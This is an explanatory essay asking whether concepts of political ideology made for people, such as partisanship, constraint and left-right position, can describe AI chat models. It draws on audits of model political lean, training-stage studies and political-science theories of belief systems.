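# Whether Human Concepts of Political Ideology Apply to AI Systems

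## The question, and how chat models come to answer political questions

Political scientists place voters, legislators and judges on left-right scales and describe their positions with words such as "liberal", "conservative" and "partisan". Researchers and journalists now put political questions to AI chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and describe the answers in the same words. Most of these audits find that the models lean left. It is less clear whether words made for people, who have interests, loyalties and a political past, can describe a chat model at all.

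The Washington Post published one such audit in June 2026. It put questions on contested American issues, among them affirmative action and birthright citizenship, to six models. As 문 (2026), in *AI 정치성향, 챗GPT ‘좌편향’…제미나이만 ‘중립’*, reported for a Korean daily, the Post switched personalisation off, asked for answers of at most 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level, and repeated each question five times to check for consistency. 문 gives the number of questions as 20, but one answer counts for 3 percent in the Post's results, which points to about thirty. A reporter then read the answers and marked whether each contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the shares:

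| Model (company) | Left-leaning only | Both sides | Right-leaning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 93% | 0% |

The right-wing social media platform Gab advertises Arya as a model with conservative principles, and Elon Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots. Arya and Grok still gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones. GPT-5.5 gave answers in favor of higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, and both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek produced arguments against the death penalty, which most Americans support.

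Mediaite calls Grok and Gemini by far the most balanced of the six models. Gemini included both sides in nearly every answer, while Grok took a single side on almost three-quarters of the questions, with its left-only and right-only answers partly cancelling out. For both models, left-only answers exceeded right-only answers by 7 percentage points. The 30-word limit probably increased the number of one-sided answers because it left little room for two positions, though Gemini usually fit both in. The reporter marked which arguments appeared in the answers, which doesn't establish that a model holds a conviction.

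Evidence for the general direction of the result goes beyond one reporter's judgment. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer showed more than 10,000 Americans answers from 24 models. On 18 of 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.

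A Google spokeswoman told the Post that the company designs Gemini to give balanced responses that favour no ideology. Anthropic's spokesman said that it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally and tests for bias before every launch. OpenAI, DeepSeek, Gab and SpaceX, which offers Grok, did not respond. Both companies that answered described their aims in building a model, so it helps to know how models are built.

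### From text predictor to assistant

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. In pretraining, the first stage, engineers feed it a very large body of human writing, split into small pieces, mostly words and parts of words. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. The main pretraining corpus of OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish their data, takes up about 4 terabytes. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a political question, it may produce an answer, another question, or an argument between invented forum users.

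Post-training turns the predictor into a model that answers questions. It usually begins with example dialogues, from which the model learns to predict the replies of a helpful assistant. Next comes training on preferences, in which a human rater or another model marks the better of two replies to the same prompt, sometimes by reference to written principles, and the procedure makes that reply more probable and the other less so. These datasets are tiny compared with the pretraining corpus (for OLMo 3, about 3 gigabytes of examples and under 1 gigabyte of preferences). Post-training produces the assistant persona, which is the character that a chat model presents when nobody has told it to play another, and the one that answered when the Post asked "ChatGPT" about the death penalty.

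A company, or a customer who builds on its model, can also begin the conversation with a system prompt, which is a block of instructions that users normally do not see. It leaves the network unchanged and works only for that conversation, but it can change political answers. Hall and his colleagues found that instructing a model to take a neutral stance made readers see less slant. Experimenters also use system prompts to add slant. In *Political Plasticity* (2026), for example, the model received an ideology in the system prompt or the user's message and then had to answer yes or no to a test question. Users also shift the answers by what they reveal about themselves.

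Political content can enter at any of these stages, even if nobody intends it. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* notes that developers make many decisions about which data to use and how a system should respond. Researchers disagree about which stage most affects a model's political answers.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three model families and used other language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 5 percent of documents in the pretraining sets leaned left or right, and the left-leaning ones outnumbered the right-leaning by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. Political documents were scarcer in OLMo 3's post-training data, at about 2.5 percent, but the imbalance was larger, at roughly 6.3 to one in the example dialogues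 and 4.5 to one in the preference data. Across eight policy areas, the stances in the data and the stances of the models had an average correlation of 0.88, and the correlation was already strong in two of the three base models. The researchers could follow a model from stage to stage only for OLMo 3, where the base model already leaned in the same direction as the later versions. Ceron and colleagues note that the correlation does not establish a cause. It also does little to separate the effects of the training stages, because all the datasets lean the same way on these eight issues, so a model that resembles one will resemble the rest.

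Other comparisons point to post-training. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models 89 political statements, each in 30 wordings. The base models scored near the middle on average, while the post-trained versions were clearly further left in all three open model families. But the base models' answers were very unsteady. One Llama base model looked moderately left-wing after one opening phrase and strongly right-wing after another. The two sets of findings may therefore conflict less than they seem to, because pretraining could leave a faint, erratic lean that post-training then makes consistent.

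The case for post-training as the source of a model's leanings is stronger for attitudes to countries. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven base models with their chat versions. Their prompts described a clash between two states, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which had acted more justifiably, A or B. The base version of Qwen 2.5, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, was close to even on China, although its pretraining data were mainly Chinese. The chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. Six of the seven model families shifted towards their maker's country or region, but seven is a small sample, and only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that base models may have leanings that multiple-choice questions don't reveal.

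The content of the post-training data seems to matter more than the name of the stage. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a preference for harmless options through the published checkpoints of two OLMo models. This preference rose sharply at the preference stage in the chat model, whose preference data ranked replies to users, but stayed near the base level throughout in the other model, whose preference data ranked the quality of reasoning. A rater's idea of a good reply to a user could carry political content in the same way, although harmlessness is not itself a political preference.

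Sometimes the intervention may be deliberate. In the Post's test, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, which matches Musk's public stance. The Decoder interprets this as a sign that someone adjusted the output on that topic. That is plausible, but we cannot tell from the answer alone whether the adjustment was made through the training data or a system prompt.

### What an ideology test does to a model

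Most audits are more rigid than the Post's. The researcher takes a questionnaire written for people, presents one fixed statement at a time, requires an answer from a short list, and converts the answers into a score. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) lists the advantages of this format: a ready-made pool of items, one-word answers, and a scale that comes with its own interpretation. It also objects that the format restricts what a model can express and looks nothing like ordinary use.

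The usual test is the Political Compass, a popular online quiz with 62 statements. Eighteen count toward an economic axis and nearly all the others toward a social one. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reconstructed the scoring and found that moving from one extreme answer to the other shifts the result by 1.11 points on average for an economic statement, compared with 0.47 for a social one. The heavier weights make up for the smaller number of economic statements, but they also mean that one odd economic answer affects the result more than two odd social ones.

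People fill in such a quiz in one sitting. They remember what they said about taxes when they reach the question on welfare, and may try to be consistent. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used a separate call, with no conversation history, for each of the 62 statements. This is good experimental practice because it prevents the order of the items from affecting the answers. But the model therefore answered each item without access to its earlier answers, and the replies were first brought together when the researcher scored them.

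Bladon and Bent used a forced choice, measuring the probability that each model assigned to the letters A and B as the next piece of text instead of having it write a reply. To reduce refusals, they also told the chat models that both sides had valid perspectives, "but if you had to choose one answer". For most models, nearly all the probability then fell on the two letters, but for the chat version of Mistral, prompted in English, only 9 percent did. That model's score therefore reflects only a small part of what it was likely to write, and Bladon and Bent flag their conclusions about it for this reason.

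Free-text answers avoid this problem, but a model's place on the economic scale still depends on which statements the questionnaire contains. Faulborn and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 agreed that people who can work but refuse to should not expect society's support. It also agreed that government should take more responsibility for seeing that everyone is provided for. The scoring counts the first answer as right-wing and the second as left-wing, though many voters would agree with both statements, so this need not be a contradiction. Results also depend on the kind of task. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found models left of centre on a Swiss policy questionnaire, but closest to the centrist parties when they had to vote on 48 real referenda.

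### The sceptical argument

Several of the people who run such tests attach a warning to their own results. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) plots models on a political map and then denies that they "possess" ideologies in a human sense; they simulate ideological responses, on the basis of correlations in their training data and the prompt. Faulborn and colleagues call language models statistical machines that have no intent behind the opinions they voice and follow no agenda. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) adds that models lack stable political identities and any loyalty to an in-group. These remarks usually take up a paragraph near the end of a paper. Spelled out, they come to an argument:

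1. Concepts of ideology presuppose a bearer with interests, group membership or a political history.
2. Language models have none of these.
3. So concepts of ideology do not describe language models.

Premise 1 is based on the idea that we use political words to describe more than people's answers to political questions. A landlord who opposes rent control has money at stake, and someone who has voted for the same party for forty years feels its defeats. When we call such people conservative or partisan, we expect them to act in certain ways, trust some people over others, and resist certain arguments. The sceptic says that without these interests and loyalties, there is only a list of answers.

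*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of premise 2. It argues that people's opinions tend towards coherence because people feel discomfort when their own views conflict, belong to communities that expect them to hold certain views, and are embarrassed when they contradict themselves in public. Models face none of these pressures, and any consistency in their answers is a by-product of the network, the training data and post-training.

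The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to keep calling a chat model liberal has to reject a premise or use the word in a weaker sense than the sceptic does.

One possible reply is that premise 1 is too strong. Faulborn and colleagues themselves take their definition of ideology from political science: a set of political ideas that are interconnected and stable. This definition refers to neither interests nor groups. Political scientists also often estimate a legislator's ideology from recorded votes, without first asking what the legislator stands to gain or how he came to his views.

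Premise 2 may also be false in some sense. A model has no childhood or class, but institutions with interests build it from texts whose authors took sides. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) draws on older work arguing that designed objects carry some of their makers' positions. It quotes an exchange about a statue, in which a child objects that no man can whip a lion and her mother reminds her that a man made the statue. The paper grants that models have no life-course and asks which aspects of a social position could still apply to them.

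Aldahoul and colleagues grant both premises but still use the vocabulary descriptively. By "LLM ideology" they mean a fairly stable pattern of expressed positions that fits on the same scale as those of human political actors, and they take no position on whether beliefs or mental states lie behind it. They justify the measurement on the grounds that the positions a model expresses could influence its users.

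These replies may work for some concepts and fail for others. Feeling attached to a party surely requires more than having a place on the left-right scale, but Premise 1 treats ideology, partisanship and the scale as if they all had the same requirements.

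## What makes a set of views an ideology

Premise 1 of the sceptical argument may be true on some definitions of ideology and false on others. *Measurement in the Age of LLMs* (O'Hagan and Schein, 2024) notes that the political scientist John Gerring catalogued hundreds of definitions in a 1997 survey. It also quotes his complaint about researchers who first devise a way of measuring and then call whatever it yields "ideology". Someone who gives a chat model an online quiz and reports its ideology is open to the same complaint.

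Some definitions of ideology refer to where a set of ideas comes from or what it does for the people who hold it, and these favour sceptics who doubt that AI systems can have ideologies. Others refer only to how the ideas fit together, and it is much harder to see why a language model could not meet them.

### Interests and needs

In the Marxist tradition, ideology is a distorted picture of society that helps a ruling class keep power. Freeden (2018), in *Political Philosophy and Ideology*, writes that Marx and Engels had no interest in the contents of ideology because they expected it to disappear once human alienation ended. In the 1920s, the sociologist Karl Mannheim widened the idea by arguing that social position shapes the thinking of every group, not only the rulers.

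Mannheim's definition excludes language models because a model belongs to no class and has no position of its own to express. Under the Marxist definition, a factory worker who believes that his employer's profits benefit everyone has absorbed an ideology that works against his own interests. A model that repeats this belief to millions of users would also serve the employer, so a Marxist could call its output ideological even though the model has no interests. But the ideology would belong to the class whose power it protects, and the model would only spread it, as a printing press does. People who call ChatGPT liberal usually have neither definition in mind.

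The psychologist John Jost argues that people adopt political beliefs that meet their needs to feel certain, to feel less threatened and to share an outlook with those around them. We have no evidence that GPT-5.5 argues for single-payer health care because doing so meets a need of this kind. The rewards used in training are not evidence of one, because engineers use them to adjust the network, and once training has stopped, the model gains nothing from an answer that would have earned a reward. The sceptical argument therefore succeeds under definitions of ideology like Jost's and Mannheim's.

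### Ideas that fit together

In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, the political scientist Philip Converse (1964) thought that diverse uses had muddled the word "ideology" and preferred "belief system". He defined this as a "configuration of ideas and attitudes" whose elements are "bound together by some form of constraint or functional interdependence", and left interests and needs out of the definition. He used "ideology" more or less as a synonym for belief systems that cover a wide range of subjects and in which politics has some importance.

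Constraint can be static or dynamic. Static constraint is how well we can predict a person's other views from one we already know. In Converse's example, a woman who opposes expanding Social Security probably also opposes nationalisation, federal aid to education and steeply progressive taxes. Dynamic constraint is the probability that a change in one of her views would require her to adjust another. Suppose she favours a policy and likes a party that supports it. If the party turns against the policy, she may change her mind about either the policy or the party. Converse calls whichever view she keeps the more central element of her belief system.

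A language model can have static constraint, because static constraint requires only a set of views. Converse measured it across many people, by checking whether those who favoured one policy also favoured another. Researchers can't calculate such a correlation from a single model, which gives only one set of answers. They can instead test whether the patterns found among people predict the model's answers, or look for correlations across many models. These methods may give opposite results. If every model took the left-wing side on every issue, the human patterns would predict their answers very well, but researchers would find no correlation across the models because their answers would not vary.

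Faulborn and colleagues, who draw on Converse, conclude that a model arguing for both sides of the political spectrum has no ideology. They therefore had GPT-4 rewrite each of their statements to express the opposite political view. Agreeing with both a statement and its opposite moved a model's score towards zero on their scale, which runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). However, a model would also score zero if it firmly took the left-wing side on half the issues and the right-wing side on the other half. A score near either end is good evidence that a model's views go together in the usual way, but a score near zero could have several explanations.

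Dynamic constraint is a harder test, because Converse defines it by what a change in one belief would "psychologically require" from the holder's own point of view. He describes an experiment in which the psychologist William McGuire scattered the parts of a few syllogisms through a long questionnaire for students. McGuire never pointed out the connections, but when the students answered again a week later, they contradicted themselves less. Answering the questions had apparently prompted them to make their beliefs more consistent. A chat model that receives each question in a separate conversation cannot do this.

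The contents of the network may still be connected. Asghari and Biały, in *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, describe how Meng and colleagues edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit also changed its answers to many related questions, so that it would place the Colosseum in front of the tower. If a similar edit to a model's position on taxes also shifted its position on welfare, that would be dynamic constraint except for the felt need to adjust. The experiment changed a factual claim rather than a political position, so it shows only that such a test is possible.

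If a model's views are consistent only because it absorbed them from text, they resemble most people's views as Converse described them. In his account, constraint comes more from society than from psychology, and least from logic. A very small number of people work out how a set of ideas fits together. Everyone else receives the ideas in packages, and many learn which ideas go together without learning why.

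The packages can also look arbitrary to outsiders. The Shakers, a religious community, practised celibacy, dressed plainly and withdrew from the secular world. Yet unlike the Amish, they prized machinery, and they built a prototype of the washing machine. A model that has learned from human writing that support for gun rights goes with support for low taxes has acquired the combination much as many voters did. The model lacks another social source of constraint that Converse describes, the shared interests of people in the same position, which he considers closest to the classic meaning of "ideology".

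Later political scientists mostly sided with the structural approach. In *Transformations of the Concept of Ideology in the Twentieth Century*, Knight (2006) traced the term through a century of the *American Political Science Review* and found underlying agreement that an ideology has coherence, stability and contrast. Gerring also treated coherence as central. Some models do badly on these criteria, though others may meet them. Gemini's views hardly contrast with anyone's if it nearly always gives both sides, and the Llama base model that swung between left and right is not stable.

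Freeden himself also defines an ideology by its structure, as a cluster of political concepts that have their meaning only together. Words such as "liberty" and "equality" each have several defensible meanings, and an ideology fixes one of them, which he calls decontesting the concept. It does this largely by combining the concept with particular others. Liberty belongs to liberalism when it is combined with individuality and human development, but to something quite remote from liberalism when it is combined with unlimited accumulation of property. Times Higher Education's *Rooms with shifting views* (1998), a review of Freeden's main book on the subject, summarises the theory as one of core, adjacent and peripheral concepts.

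To apply this to a chat model, we would look at which meaning of "fairness" it uses when nobody has supplied one. If it settles a question about school admissions by treating fairness as equal outcomes, it has decontested the term, at least in that answer. Merely listing three meanings would not count. Freeden says that ideologies not only arrange words but also meet a need for social identity and compete for control over public language. These claims are about what ideologies do in a society, though, and a model could use the same arrangement of words without having that need.

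| Definition | What the holder must have | Could a language model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that protect a ruling class (Marx) | A place in a class society, which the ideas distort | No, though its output could serve a class |
| Ideas that express a social position (Mannheim) | Membership of a group with such a position | No |
| Beliefs that meet psychological needs (Jost) | Needs for certainty, safety and a shared outlook | No, as far as anyone knows |
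| Static constraint | Views that allow us to predict its other views | Yes |
| Dynamic constraint | A felt need to adjust when one view changes | Perhaps the adjustment; we have no evidence of the feeling |
| Coherence, stability and contrast | Views that fit together, last, and differ from rival views | Yes, but some models fail |
| An arrangement of decontested concepts | A settled use of contested words | Yes, if it keeps to one without instruction |

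### Manifestos, newspapers, legislators and voters

We call party manifestos socialist or conservative even though they have no interests, needs or memories. The structural definitions allow this because a manifesto combines policies in a recognisable way and gives "freedom" or "fairness" a definite meaning. A sceptic can reply that these labels really describe the party, whose members argued over the text, approved it and will campaign on it. This is a good reply, and chat models are odd in this respect because no known committee adopted, for example, GPT-5.5's position on taxing the wealthy. Its answers are more like a manifesto that no party has endorsed. We can classify such a text by its contents, but that doesn't show that anyone has a political programme.

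A newspaper's editorial line is a closer comparison, because it extends to questions that have not come up yet. It can outlast every member of the staff. An editorial writer with quite different politics can follow it, and her editor will send back an article that contradicts last month's. The paper's practice keeps the line consistent, whatever individual writers believe. A chat model that keeps answering new questions in the same political direction resembles a newspaper in that respect. But editors usually know what their line is and can defend it or drop it, while a company may train a political leaning into its model without choosing to.

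A legislator who always votes as the whip, the official in charge of party discipline, tells him to has a perfectly constrained record, whatever his own opinions are. If we know his party and one of his votes, we can predict the others, and an ideal-point estimate, which infers a position from votes, would place him with his colleagues. We can tell that he is following the party if he reverses his position on trade when it does and adjusts nothing else to fit. A free vote would also reveal this. When a system prompt tells a model to be conservative, there is the same doubt about whether its answers reflect its own views, and researchers can remove the prompt and ask again. They can't remove post-training so easily. The comparison is also weaker for post-training, because the legislator has opinions of his own behind his votes, but there may be no other set of opinions behind the assistant's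 answers.

The voter without consistent views is a problem for the sceptic. Converse's interviewers met a man who called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood for the working man against the rich and he was a working man. Yet he felt strongly that the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, and his answers on other issues had no connection with socialist doctrine either. Converse thought the man would have answered differently if the question had mentioned what good Socialists believe. This voter had interests, a group and a loyalty, which is all that premise 1 requires, but he had very little ideology in the structural sense.

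### How many people pass the test

Converse found that such voters were normal. He used interviews from 1956 in which a national sample of Americans discussed the parties and candidates in their own words. Only 2.5 percent relied actively on an abstract yardstick such as the liberal-conservative scale. Another 9 percent mentioned one but didn't rely on it much or didn't clearly understand it. The largest group, 42 percent, judged parties by what they would do for farmers, workers or other groups. About a quarter credited or blamed parties for good and bad times, or cared about a single policy, and 22.5 percent mentioned no issues at all.

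In 1960 the interviewers returned to the same people and asked which party was more conservative and what that meant. By Converse's count, 37 percent could not say what the distinction meant and 17 percent understood it broadly. Many of the rest thought it was about spending. One respondent said the Republicans were more conservative because they were more saving with money and natural resources.

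Converse tested whether these people had well-organised opinions but couldn't put them into words. He compared the answers of 1958 candidates for Congress with those of the general public on much the same policy questions, including jobs, schools, housing and foreign aid. The table gives the average strength of association between answers to different questions within each group, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect association.

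| Association between | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Domestic and foreign issues | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Issues and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

The link between the candidates' views on domestic policy and their views on foreign policy was about as strong as the link between the public's views on different domestic issues.

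Converse took these weak correlations as evidence that mass belief systems are fragmented and narrow (Coppock and Green 2022), and political scientists have argued ever since about how much to read into them. One objection is that vague survey questions produce noisy answers, which lower correlations even when people's opinions are firm. Combining several questions into an index reduces the problem. Kalmoe (2020) used such indices, along with questions about values and political self-description, in American surveys covering four decades, and still found coherent and stable ideological orientations only among the most knowledgeable 20 to 30 percent of citizens. He adds that population averages overstate how ideological most people are and understate it for the knowledgeable minority. So Converse's 2.5 percent, which came from a demanding test of how people talk, probably undercounts people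 with organised views, but they still appear to be a minority.

If ideology requires strong constraint, most voters don't have one, and lacking one would hardly set language models apart from people. A sceptic who holds that voters have ideologies and models don't has to appeal to interests, needs or loyalties instead. That is a legitimate use of the word, but it is not the definition political scientists use when they measure constraint. Noise affects the measurement of models as well as people. When Faulborn and colleagues put each statement in 30 wordings, they were dealing with the same problem survey researchers face when a single question gives an unreliable answer.

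### Knowing an ideology and holding one

Converse attributed constraint mainly to information, because the people who knew most about politics had the most organised views. His explanation concerns people who already sympathise with one side and then learn what else that side believes. A chat model trained on an enormous amount of political writing has learned what every side believes, so his explanation doesn't imply that its views will be as organised as those of a candidate for Congress.

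O'Hagan and Schein asked GPT-3.5 to score each member of the US Senate in the 114th Congress on a left-right scale. Its scores correlated highly with established measures derived from senators' votes, their campaign contributions and the words they used. The researchers also asked models to describe the policies that a lawmaker at a given point on the scale, such as +3, might support on each of 18 issues, and then had another model score the descriptions. These scores were surprisingly consistent with the requested positions. A model that can write coherently from many points on the scale has learned which political views go together. Because it can write from so many positions, a coherent conservative answer from it is weak evidence that it holds conservative views.

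Language models' knowledge of political parties has gaps. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) tested seven models on eight parties in Japan and South Korea, using trained coders' records of how much of each manifesto dealt with a given issue. When asked which of four parties emphasised an issue most, the models were right 58.1 percent of the time, compared with 22.2 percent for always naming the same party. When asked to place one party on a four-level scale of emphasis, they were right only 22.4 percent of the time, compared with 37.9 percent for always choosing the lowest level. They usually placed the parties too high. They could use the scale, since they reached 95.6 percent when the prompt supplied the correct levels. The paper suggests this is because ordinary writing often compares parties but rarely states how much each one emphasises an issue. The data cover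 how much the parties wrote about an issue, not which side they took.

Applying an ideology to a new problem takes more than knowing where parties stand. Asghari and Biały invented a world of thinking geometric shapes, in which shapes with fewer angles can more easily join the Highest Council, though no shape chooses its angles. They asked seven models what would make this world just according to John Rawls or Robert Nozick. Rawls accepted inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off, while Nozick accepted any distribution that came about through just acquisition and voluntary exchange. Asghari and Biały graded the replies as they would students' essays.

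Only one model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-preview, did well in every respect. For Rawls, it considered whether a council of triangles and squares might be acceptable if its decisions improved the lives of pentagons and hexagons. For Nozick, it concluded that the system was just if the shapes had acquired their angles justly and nobody had violated anyone's rights. Some smaller models did much worse, and one of them credited Nozick with Rawls's principle of improving the position of the worst-off. Asghari and Biały admit that a conversational reply in which the model reconsiders its answer may impress a grader more than a list of bullet points. They take the results as a sign that models may contain something like maps of political concepts, and say that only a study of the network's internals could confirm this.

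QwQ produced competent Rawlsian and Nozickian answers, though nobody can consistently hold both theories. A philosophy student can do the same in an exam. Freeden distinguishes people who express an ideology from scholars who study it. A historian of fascism may know the doctrine better than most fascists did, but she doesn't tend to use it when making up her own mind. To hold an ideology in the structural sense, a model would have to rely on one of the many arrangements it can reproduce when the prompt doesn't specify one.

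Asghari and Biały named a philosopher in every prompt, so their results cannot show whether QwQ has such a tendency. To test whether QwQ holds a political theory, researchers could keep the scenario but leave out the philosophers' names. They would ask QwQ whether the Highest Council is just, vary who benefits and how the shapes got their angles, and check whether its verdicts kept following one theory.

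## What a position on the left-right scale means for a language model

Most audits of language models report a position on a left-right scale, such as "slightly left of centre" or "close to a strong Democrat". Few test whether a model follows a political theory. A person's position on the scale is useful because it summarises their answers to many questions and lets us guess their answers to others. Whether a model's position does the same depends on how researchers built the scale and whose answers they used.

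### How researchers build a scale from people's answers

Suppose a table records people's answers to policy questions, with one row per person and one column per question. If the people who support stricter gun laws also tend to support higher taxes and legal abortion, a single number per person can reproduce a good part of the table. A statistical procedure finds the dimension along which respondents differ most, and researchers name its ends "left" and "right" only after seeing which respondents fall at each end. The scale depends on being able to predict a person's views on one issue from their views on another, which Converse called static constraint. Without it, no single number could summarise views on taxes, guns and abortion.

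A single number describes political positions more fully in some populations than in others. Aldahoul and colleagues found that one dimension accounted for 32 percent of the variation in 60,000 American voters' answers to 46 policy questions. In Congress, the main dimension separated Democrats from Republicans almost completely.

Political scientists often use an ideal-point model, which gives the probability that a respondent agrees with a statement or votes for a bill:

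P(agree) = F(βθ − α)

- θ (theta) is the respondent's ideal point, or position on the scale, with negative numbers on the left and positive numbers on the right.
- β (beta) is the statement's discrimination, or how strongly the answer depends on the respondent's position. It is positive if agreement is more common on the right, negative if agreement is more common on the left, and zero if position makes no difference.
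- α (alpha) is the statement's difficulty. The higher it is, the less likely anyone at a given position is to agree.
- F is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A common choice is F(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which equals 0.5 when x is 0.

For a statement with β = 2 and α = 0, a respondent at θ = 1 agrees with probability 0.88 and a respondent at θ = −1 with probability 0.12. If α rises to 2, the respondent at θ = 1 agrees with probability 0.5. Software estimates all the positions, discriminations and difficulties together by searching for the values that make the observed answers most probable. The answers don't determine which end of the scale is the right, so researchers have to choose. For the Supreme Court, Aldahoul and colleagues fixed Antonin Scalia on the positive side and Ruth Bader Ginsburg on the negative side.

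The makers of the Political Compass chose its weights themselves, and they have published little about how they developed or tested its statements, as Faulborn and colleagues complain. One of the 62 statements is about astrology. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), an early study that gave the quiz to language models, listed unclear scoring, vague wording and a focus on Western debates among the quiz's faults.

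### Two ways to score zero

In this example, two respondents answer each of four statements ten times, since auditors often repeat their questions to a model. Every statement has β = 1 and α = 0, so agreeing is the right-wing answer and all four discriminate equally.

| Statement | Respondent A agrees | Respondent B agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 2 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
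| 4 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Total | 20 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

A is firmly left on two statements and firmly right on the other two. B is a true centrist as the formula defines one, because a respondent at θ = 0 agrees with each of these statements half the time. Since the statements discriminate equally, the estimate depends only on the total number of agreements. For both respondents, the probability of their answers is

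F(θ)^20 × (1 − F(θ))^20

The likelihood is largest when F(θ) = 0.5, which means θ = 0, so both respondents score zero with the same margin of error. We can tell them apart only by looking at their answers to each statement. If a true centrist answered a statement ten times, all ten answers would match in only about one of every 500 attempts. A's ten answers matched on all four statements.

Aldahoul and colleagues point out that a moderate voter may hold moderate opinions, no opinions, or strong opinions that offset each other, and that political scientists disagree about which is most common in the United States. A language model can also score in the middle because its answers don't depend on what the question says. The base version of Mistral Nemo chose whichever of "Support" and "Oppose" came first on every item. Averaging over the two orders would have placed it exactly in the center.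 Aldahoul and colleagues left it out of their comparison of base and chat models.

### Models beside legislators, justices and voters

In the revised version of their study, Aldahoul and colleagues placed 43 models on the same scales as three groups of Americans, omitting a few from some comparisons. They told the models to pretend to be a member of the House of Representatives voting on bills, a Supreme Court justice choosing a side in a case, and a voter answering a survey.

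| Comparison group | Material | Where the models fell |
|---|---|---|
| 1,327 members of Congress since 2007 | 1,221 floor votes | Left of the typical Republican, across nearly the whole gap between the parties |
| 16 Supreme Court justices since 2006 | 1,749 cases | All to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy |
| 60,000 voters in a 2022 survey | 46 policy questions | All on the Democratic side, some well to the left of the average strong Democrat |

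The legislators' votes also produced a second dimension, which political scientists usually connect with civil rights. Most models were more liberal than the Democratic median on it. So the same models look moderate or very liberal depending on the comparison.

The order of the models also changes across the three scales. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models when it voted on bills and among the closest to the centre when it decided cases, but one of the four most liberal when it answered the voter survey. Phi 3.5 MoE was one of the most liberal models on the bills but one of the three most conservative on the survey. If all three scales measured one disposition, we would expect the order to stay roughly the same.

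Aldahoul and colleagues call the positions role-conditioned, meaning that they describe what a model expresses when playing a given role. But when they removed the instruction to pretend from the voter survey, the models' answers stayed fairly close to the originals, with an average agreement of about 0.7 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several models refused when asked to answer "as an LLM", but among those that still answered most questions, agreement with the original answers was above 0.6. A model whose position differs between the survey and the bills may therefore be responding less to the role than to the difference between a plain policy question and a description of legislation.

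The study's main claim is that models with moderate overall scores often give strongly partisan answers that offset each other, as many moderate voters do. Mistral Large, for example, gave liberal answers on health care, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. Among the eight models with results shown by issue, Claude was the most conservative on abortion and Gemini on climate.

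This description fits the voter survey poorly, because the models took few positions on the right to offset those on the left. Across all models and issues, about half the positions were to the left of the average strong Democrat, and only about 3 percent were to the right of the average strong Republican. Aldahoul and colleagues also coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1 and calculated the variance of each respondent's answers, where 1 means an even split and 0 means that every answer falls on the same side. The median voter had a variance of 0.79, a split of about 73 to 27. The average was 0.61 for strong partisans and 0.60 for models, a split of a little over four to one, so the models were about as one-sided as strong partisans on the survey.

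Post-training may account for much of this. The base versions of three model families were at least as inconsistent as the median voter, and most scored near the centre. Their chat versions scored closer to strong Democrats and were as one-sided as strong partisans.

The court cases appear to fit the claim better. For each case, Aldahoul and colleagues recorded whether a model sided with the usual Republican or the usual Democratic vote. The median variance was 0.99, which corresponds to a split of about 55 to 45. They also describe the bills as evenly split, but the median variance there was 0.66, which corresponds to about 79 to 21. They explain the even splits by saying that the text of a bill or case rarely makes clear which side is conservative. If so, an even split on the cases may not reflect strong positions on both sides. A model that couldn't tell which side was conservative would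 split its votes the same way, and this measure of variance depends only on the split.

### Whether the questions work the same way for models

The voter comparison analyzed about 40 models together with 60,000 people, so the people's answers determined almost everything about the scale. The models were placed on it according to how human answers vary together. This is legitimate only if the scale has measurement invariance, meaning that test items relate to the trait in the same way in both groups. In the formula, α and β have to be the same for models as for people, so that a model and a voter at the same θ are equally likely to agree with each statement.

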